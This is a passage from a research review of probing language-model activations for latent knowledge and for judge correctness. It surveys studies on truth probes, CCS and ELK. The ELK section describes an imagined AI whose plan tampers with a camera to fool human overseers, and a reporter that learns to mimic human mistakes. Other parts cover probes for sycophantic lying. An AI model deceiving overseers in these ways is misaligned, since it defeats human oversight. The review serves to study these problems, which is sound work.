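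*AJ-Bench* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to inspect the results of an AI agent's work. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged worse with reasoning on. GPT-5-mini generally judged better with medium effort than with low effort, but high effort didn't consistently improve on medium. When a judge can use tools to check the work, choosing the right check may matter more than reasoning at length.

### Predicting success before the model writes

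A probe can test how much a model's activations contain before it starts to write. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded six models' activations at the last token of a question, then let each model answer. Their probe used the difference between the average activations for questions answered correctly and incorrectly:

$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

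A new question scores higher the further its activations lie in this direction. The researchers found the direction using trivia questions and tested it on five other datasets. The table gives the range across the six models of AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trivia, the training dataset | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
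| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The researchers conclude that factual and mathematical success may lie along different directions. But the good results on simple arithmetic questions, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", suggest that the number of steps may matter more than whether a question is about facts or numbers. GSM8K problems take several steps, so a model may be unable to tell from the question alone whether it will get every step right.

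That cannot be the whole explanation, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset, including GSM8K, did reasonably well. The activations therefore contained some information about success before the model answered. A probe trained on GSM8K might detect which problems are hard, while one trained on trivia might detect which facts are familiar. The low scores in the table show only that the trivia direction did not transfer.

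The probe's task also differs from a judge's, because the probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before there is an answer to read. A judge reading a finished solution can use its intermediate results without having to write them, so it may be able to check the solution even when predicting success isn't possible.

### Following correctness through the reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed models while they reasoned. A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait" and tries again. The researchers split the reasoning at such words and used another model to label each intermediate answer as correct or incorrect. They trained probes to predict these labels from the last-layer activations at the end of each part. Many of the best probes were linear.

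For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, a set of harder problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but a probe trained on GSM8K scored just 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

The signal was present before the model stated its next answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% when the answer was complete. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through that part of the reasoning, 10% lower halfway through and 5% lower near the end. The early signal could reflect an early judgement, but later parts of the reasoning follow earlier attempts, so the model may be repeating an answer it has already reached. The rise in accuracy towards the end fits the view that writing adds information.

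The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning once the probe's confidence in an answer was high. This cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The activations therefore contained enough information to justify stopping before the model would have stopped on its own. Written steps that are necessary at first can thus become redundant before the reasoning ends.

A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was much worse than probes on reasoning models at predicting whether the model's answers to MATH problems were correct. Llama had no training in long reasoning, and the researchers suggest that such training strengthens the internal signal of correctness. If so, results from probes on ordinary chat models may understate what reasoning models represent.

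This experiment shows that correctness can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence from a narrower case. They trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general reasoning model, but checking whether a sum equals a target is much simpler than judging a proof or an essay.

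### Reading a judge after it has reasoned

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to judges that had already reasoned in writing. The judge compares two answers, describes its uncertainty and gives a verdict. The probe doesn't choose an answer itself, but reads the residual stream at the last token to estimate the probability that the judge's verdict is correct.

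The researchers trained it on labelled verdicts from PPE by minimising the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. They then measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The expected calibration error groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a judge is 90% confident in a group of verdicts and right about 70% of them, the gap is 0.20.

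The table shows this error for J1 70B. The alternatives to the probe are the judge's stated confidence and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| PPE Preference | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |

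The probe did best on both parts of PPE and on JudgeBench, which was not in its training data. Most of the other seven judges gave similar results, although majority voting was slightly better for Qwen 32B on PPE Preference. The probe needs about a tenth of the compute of majority voting because the judge reasons once instead of ten times. It doesn't save compute compared with an ordinary reasoning verdict, since the judge still has to write its reasoning first.

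On RewardBench, the probe's confidence estimates were too low. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark being easier, which makes an overconfident judge look well calibrated. The training data could also explain the low estimates. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in training and the probe learns to output 0.70 for every verdict. The probe would be perfectly calibrated on similar data, but on a benchmark where the judge is right 93% of the time, its calibration error would be 0.23.

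A probe like that would also be useless for finding mistakes, so good calibration does not show that a probe can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC measures that ability, and on JudgeBench the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.71. They beat the judges' stated confidence for six of seven judges, but by less than 0.03 for five of those six. For GPT-OSS 20B, stated confidence was better. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from rescaling information the judges had already expressed. It would be fairer to compare the probes with stated confidence that had been rescaled using the same labelled verdicts.

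### Why a late probe combines two sources

A probe placed after the reasoning can use an assessment that existed beforehand, a result the reasoning produced, or a phrase such as "I am not certain". Radharapu and colleagues asked judges to express doubt partly so that the probe could use such phrases. The probe's success is not evidence of latent knowledge, because a reader might get the same information from the text.

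To separate these sources, a researcher could train one probe at the end of the prompt, another after the reasoning, and a text classifier on the written reasoning alone. Suppose they predicted correct verdicts with 60%, 75% and 74% accuracy. The text would contain nearly all of the information that gave the late probe its advantage over the early one. If the text classifier reached only 62%, the activations would contain information missing from the written reasoning.

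### Which judgements need written steps

The early-judgement account fits assessments that a model can make from cues in the text or facts it can recall in one step. These include whether a summary is fluent, whether a reply is plainly unsafe and which country a city is in. Reasoning added little to knowledge and safety verdicts in the *Reasoning Is Not Free* experiments, and brief explanations made expected scores for single answers less useful. For these assessments, it makes most sense to read out the judgement before the reasoning.

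Written steps are more likely to be necessary when a verdict depends on intermediate results, as it does for many proofs, programs and calculations. The gains from reasoning in maths and coding support this. The poor results of Mukherjee and Sitaram's early probes on JudgeBench also support it, though Girrbach and colleagues reported much higher scores on that benchmark.

Whether written reasoning helps does not depend simply on whether a task is subjective or objective. A judge can recall a simple fact without reasoning, but may need to compare events many pages apart to judge a long story. In *Beyond Correctness*, reward models that wrote reasoning did better on creative texts, although their training also differed from that of the other models.

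None of these studies compares a probe with a strong reasoning judge given the same labels and compute. *JudgeBreak* trained its probes on labels but used GPT-5.4 as a zero-shot judge, and Radharapu and colleagues' probe predicts a reasoning judge's errors rather than making its own judgements. A direct test could start from the Llama model that Whitehouse and colleagues used for J1 and train a probe on the same 22,000 pairs. J1's pairwise judges write about 500 tokens before each verdict. To match that compute, the probe could read each pair in both orders or run on a somewhat larger model.

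## Do models hold factual knowledge that their answers do not show?

When a probe is trained on human preferences, it is hard to tell whether it detects the LLM judge's own assessment or the raters' tastes. Questions of fact allow a cleaner test because their answers don't depend on what anyone prefers. For example, researchers can ask a model which company made a certain bus and check whether its activations favour the right answer even when its reply is wrong.

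The earliest work asked models to assess their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True). They reported encouraging results that improved with scale. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. But other researchers later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements, according to Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025).

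Liu and colleagues compared probes with models' stated answers in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They attributed most disagreements to different pathways inside the model and only a few to deception. So a probe that contradicts an answer is not by itself a sign that the model is withholding the truth.

### Where in an answer the signal lies

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token they read. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The probes predicted correctness well just after the question, less well as the model wrote, and best at the exact answer.

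The table shows AUROC for two of the models on trivia, maths and WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to. The output score is the model's lowest confidence in any token of the exact answer.

| Read-out | Mistral 7B: trivia | WinoBias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
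| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer did best throughout, although it beat the output score by only 0.04 on Llama's trivia answers. Its lead was largest on WinoBias. But probing at the end of the WinoBias question, before the model had written anything, already gave a score of at least 0.80. Much of the signal there must therefore concern which questions the model tends to get wrong.

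Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of errors. The probes recognised questions that would produce more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model would keep repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67), an error that repeated sampling doesn't expose either.

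### Choosing among sampled answers

A probe that detects only difficult questions cannot choose between two answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the probe detects more than difficulty by having it pick one of the 30 answers to each question, which improved accuracy on all three datasets. The gains reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer, but were minimal where it was mostly right. Some of the large gains follow from the grouping, because the model's ordinary answer is a very low baseline on questions it usually gets wrong.

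A probe may also choose well for superficial reasons. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four answers found a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line found a correct one for 35. On the 32 questions where all four answers were complete enough to parse, the probe succeeded on 27 and the selector on 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

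*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found a similar problem when models wrote logical conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the model's activations reached 0.818. The model's wrong answers were often fragments, which are easy to spot without activations. Short factual answers offer fewer such cues.

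### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs that it ranks the right way round. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of plausible incorrect ones and $S$ a method of scoring answers, then

$$K(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |B|}, \qquad a \in A,\; b \in B.$$

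By this definition, a model has full knowledge when $K = 1$. The score can come from the output or from the activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge, a form of latent knowledge, if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than any output score.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored five answers using Gemma 2 9B. It leaves out a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis, which every method scored close to zero.

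| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By the probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", but "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of the incorrect answers, so $K = 2/6 = 0.33$. P(True) ranks three pairs correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so $K = 1$.

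$K$ depends only on the order of the answers' scores, so a model can have full knowledge of a fact even when the probe gives the correct answers low scores. In this example, the probe estimated that each answer had less than a 0.5 probability of being correct, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected both correct answers. It also scored "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each gave 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another LLM graded the answers. The researchers added the reference answer when it was missing from the samples, which happened for 64% of questions. They trained the probe on other questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the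 same model. This taught the probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones, not just to recognise questions the model could answer.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score, so if the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every combination, so these models were better at checking an answer than at writing it.

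### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For about one in eight of these questions (7.2% of all questions), the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer.

A random ranking would produce the same rate if a model gave only seven different wrong answers to each question, because the reference would then come first one time in eight. The 1,000 samples of obscure names probably included many more different wrong answers, so luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

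The form of the answers is a more serious worry. The correct answers used to train the probe were the model's most probable replies, while the researchers sampled the wrong ones at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd wording. The probe may have learned partly to give higher scores to clean, complete names, and the reference answers came from a database of such names. The researchers could test this by adding the reference answer from a different question, such as another author's name, to the candidates. If the probe often ranked that answer first too, it would be responding to form.

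The practical benefit was small when the probe had to choose from answers the models had written. The table shows average accuracy across the three models.

| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the samples | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

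The probe gained 2.5 points by itself and another 8.3 points only when the researchers supplied the right answer. A perfect selector would have gained 23 points from the samples alone, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models had written.

### How much already reaches the output

Some knowledge that seems hidden is visible in the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had a single change that made it invalid. The smallest model answered "YES" every time, yet a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

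The cause was mostly a misplaced threshold. A model restricted to "YES" and "NO" picks "YES" whenever its raw score for "YES" is higher than its score for "NO". Suppose "YES" leads by about 4 points for valid conclusions and 2 points for invalid ones. The model would always answer "YES", but a rule that accepts only leads above 3 would separate the two. In the real data, the leads for valid and invalid conclusions overlapped, but moving the threshold still raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

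| Qwen3 model | Written accuracy | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUROC, lead of "YES" over "NO" | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written accuracy was lower than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a good criticism of any study that compares a probe only with written answers. It doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, where the probe ranked the answers better than P(True) did. $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order.

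The tasks may explain the different results. A model can check a conclusion against premises in its prompt, but it has to recall an obscure musician's record label from training. The gap between probe and output also varied by task in Villuri and colleagues' experiments. When the 0.6B model had to track a few moves across a grid, the probe scored 0.704 and the output scored 0.587.

### Does the gap shrink in newer models?

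The probe's lead on logic fell from 0.076 to 0.008 as the Qwen3 models grew, but this result covers only one task and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot probe closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, through their answers alone.

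One study tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the passage that led up to it. It counted as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two of these questions asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

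GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share stored but not recalled rose as high as 40% without reasoning. Larger models can therefore have more unexpressed knowledge because they store more.

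The definitions widen the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counts as stored after one success, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four about 66% of the time. Still, the definitions don't explain why reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models such as GPT-5 did not know directly.

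Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall hidden knowledge only in the right context. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports this, reporting that reasoning produced correct answers that were effectively unreachable without it, even when the model was sampled many times. *Inside-Out* asked for an answer with no other text, so some of the answers that never appeared might have appeared if the model could have reasoned first.

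### Do truth probes transfer?

If models had one internal signal of truth, a probe trained on some facts should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets. Most probes appeared to do better than chance, but few beat the output scores on the new dataset. Transfer worked best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. These results may overstate transfer, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal had reversed, so a probe that preferred false answers on a new dataset would look successful.

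*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another type, expectation-inverted lying, scored 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Training on all the types together produced a probe that worked on every one, so a shared direction exists, although probes trained on narrower data may not find it.

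Changing how a statement is written can also weaken the signal. Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements to test whether the activations still separated true from false, not just whether an old probe still worked. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes and got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. P(True), which is read from the model's output, also got worse. Llama 3.1 70B had the least robust activations of the models compared, so scale did not solve the problem for probes.

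Other changes reduce probe accuracy less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain statements still worked on similar statements in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3 8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or".

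*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's activations may represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This happened mainly with claims related to the conversation, while general facts were mostly still represented as factual. A developer who tests a probe only on general facts could therefore miss these changes.

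These failures raise doubts about what the probes detect. The role-playing paper warns that its probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

### From facts to matters of taste

Some of these findings should apply to LLM judges, which also assess answers they are given. Models seem to recognise correct answers more easily than they produce them. P(True) outperformed the probability of writing an answer throughout *Inside-Out*. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but no harder when the questions were multiple choice. A judge's verdict probabilities are the counterpart of P(True), so they remain the baseline for a probe to beat.

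A probe may also fail on inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on. One trained to detect factual errors may not detect an incoherent story, and one tested on short prompts may fail after a long conversation. The probes that Maiya and colleagues trained without labels transferred between news summaries and common-sense questions with little loss, but those tests did not include typos, translations or long conversations.

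Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge is harder to apply to judgements such as "this story is more coherent" than to facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Someone must sort the answers into correct and incorrect before measuring $K$, and for such judgements they have only raters' opinions to go on. Sorting is difficult even for facts. Gekhman and colleagues considered 24 types of question and classed half of them as poorly defined. For example, a city and a country could both be right answers to "Where is X located?"

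Suppose six out of ten raters find Story A more coherent than Story B. The majority label is A, so a judge that favours B counts as wrong, although four raters agree with it. Another ten raters might favour B, and the same activations in the judge would then count as knowledge instead of error.

A model could hold the related knowledge that most people in a certain group prefer Story A, which a survey could check. But a judge that chooses Story B may hold this knowledge and be applying a different standard.

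Many judgements combine facts and taste. Judging a summary, for example, can involve checking whether it makes claims that are missing from the article, which is largely a matter of fact, and deciding how well it reads, which is largely a matter of taste. A test of latent knowledge in judges should start with the factual part. JudgeBench comes close to testing only this part, but the two studies that probed judges on it got conflicting results.

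## Does a judgement that can be decoded count as the model's own knowledge?

If a probe can pick the summary people prefer, the judge's activations contain something that correlates with people's preferences. This could be the judge's own assessment of the summaries or its prediction of what people would say about them. The preference labels cannot distinguish the two, because either would match the labels.

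### What a model knows and what people would say

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after many possible plans, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. Some plans would let someone steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. A person watching that video would approve of the plan. But the system could not have predicted the video accurately without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation.

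To extract this information, developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also works on harder ones. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator would convert what the system has inferred into an answer. A human simulator would give the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the reporter. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

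The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, discusses a possible fix, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. But a human simulator could vary its answers by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events a person would consider possible.

A probe on a judge's activations is a simple kind of reporter. Suppose its training set contains 1,000 pairs of summaries, and in 50 of them the raters preferred a summary with a false claim that they had overlooked. If the judge's own assessment favoured the other summary in those 50 pairs because of the false claims, and agreed with the raters on the rest, a probe that read this assessment would match 950 labels. Training would favour a probe that instead read the judge's prediction of what the raters would prefer, if that prediction matched all 1,000.

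Unlike the reporter in the thought experiment, a linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so it can only read a prediction of people's reactions that the model has already made. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, think that language models probably represent other people's beliefs, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text. The judges that Maiya and colleagues studied were also trained on human preferences, which is another reason they might represent what people like.

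The difference matters when a developer wants to find factual errors that readers miss, which requires the direct translator. If the developer only wants to know which story readers will enjoy, a prediction of readers' reactions is enough.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid copying people's mistakes by training probes without labels. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from the same contrast pairs as the principal-component probe but uses a rule of logic to find the direction. The answer to "Are cats mammals?" cannot be both yes and no. If a probe gives a probability $p^+$ that the copy ending in "Yes" is true and $p^-$ that the copy ending in "No" is true, the two should add up to 1. The loss for each question is

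$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that achieves this by always outputting 0.5. To answer the question, the researchers average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives the probability of "Yes" in the last column below.

| Probe's response to "Are cats mammals?" | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss | Probability of "Yes" |
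|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The loss rules out the second and third probes but doesn't distinguish the first from the last. As with a principal component, reversing a probe's sign fixes it if it is wrong on nearly every question, but not if it is wrong on half of them.

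CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, about one point more than the principal-component version. Burns and colleagues also tested it with prompts that began with a series of questions and wrong answers, meant to make the models' own answers worse. Most models' answers changed little, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

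UnifiedQA seems to know the answer and fail to give it, but a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have struggled with an unusual prompt instead of imitating the mistakes. CCS also stayed accurate only when it read the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When it read the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Why logical consistency is not enough

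Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS condition perfectly by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could assign $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to every question with an even number of words, and $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ to every other question. Its loss would be zero, and it would answer "Yes" whenever the number of words is even. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any probe and any choice of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

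The theorems show that such probes exist, but the researchers acknowledge that the theorems do not show that training would find them, or that a linear probe could compute their outputs from the activations. The probe CCS finds depends on which is easiest to find, so the researchers used distractions to test which one it finds.

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, the principal component and a clustering method all fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The principal component and the clustering method had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as had many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

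A second experiment used a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, who was right or wrong about each review at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily mean the probes had found Alice's beliefs. The prompt contained "Alice thinks it is positive" and ended with "positive" or "negative", so a probe could have detected whether that last word matched the one in Alice's opinion.

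The third experiment avoided that problem. The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies, but it did not include her answer to the final question. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other two methods mostly gave the correct one.

### Removing a distraction

The word "Banana" can survive when one copy of a prompt is subtracted from the other, even though it appears in both. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "negative" followed by "Banana", so the difference between the "positive" and "negative" copies depends slightly on the added word. In this simplified example, the first number is that difference and the second is the review's sentiment.

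| Pair | Difference between copies | After subtracting the overall mean | After subtracting each group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, good review | (3, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Banana, bad review | (3, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Shed, good review | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Shed, bad review | (1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

The overall mean is (2, 0). After subtracting it, the pairs vary more in the first number than in the second, so the first principal component separates "Banana" from "Shed". Subtracting a separate mean for each group leaves only the sentiment.

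Laurito and colleagues call this cluster normalisation. They find the groups without knowing what the distraction is by averaging the activations of each pair's two copies and clustering the averages. Averaging cancels the difference between a true copy and a false one, so the clusters should not reflect the answer itself, though they say this needs more study. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral 7B.

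| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation made both probes work despite the random words. It also helped CCS with Alice's opinion, but made almost no difference to the principal-component probe, the kind Maiya and colleagues used for judging.

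The replication also suggests that the original results hold better for some models than for others. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral 7B followed Alice's opinion, but most were near chance on the reviews. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the experiment in which Alice misclassifies companies, and CCS remained accurate with or without their correction.

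Burns replied differently to this kind of objection, suggesting that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, because a model could have a feature for the beliefs of every group or character it has learned to imitate.

### What this means for judge probes

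The consistency condition seems to contribute little to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal component agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The objection therefore also applies to Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probe. It concerns their central assumption that the judgement is the most prominent difference between the two copies of a prompt.

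In a judging task, length could distract a probe as "Banana" did. But length can't easily explain the results on ROCStories, where probes trained without labels on other datasets almost always picked the right ending, because a direction that follows an arbitrary distraction would not do that. On the summaries and stories, where these probes were less accurate, a distraction could account for more of the result.

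Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe tracks the model's own judgement or someone else's opinion, because a direction that tracked what a sensible reader would say would also pick the right story ending. A researcher could test for this by adding a sentence such as "Alice, an experienced editor, prefers Summary 2" to the judging prompt, choosing at random which summary Alice prefers, and checking whether the probe's output follows her stated preference or the quality of the summaries.

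A probe's results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to assess true and false answers, some of them based on common misconceptions. The principal-component probe scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with one that introduced the careful answers of a "Professor Smith". Cluster normalisation changed neither figure. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect and argued that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. On this view, the probe may be detecting what the professor would say, and it is unclear whether the model's own knowledge is the same.

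A less troubling explanation is that the information was always there and the instructions mainly made it more prominent. Logistic regression with labels scored 0.81 with every version of the prompt. Instructions to be careful produced the same score of 0.79 without mentioning a professor, so the improvement did not depend on imitating a character. Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires a model to evaluate a statement while reading it, not just to be capable of evaluating it, and instructions to be careful may encourage that.

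### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

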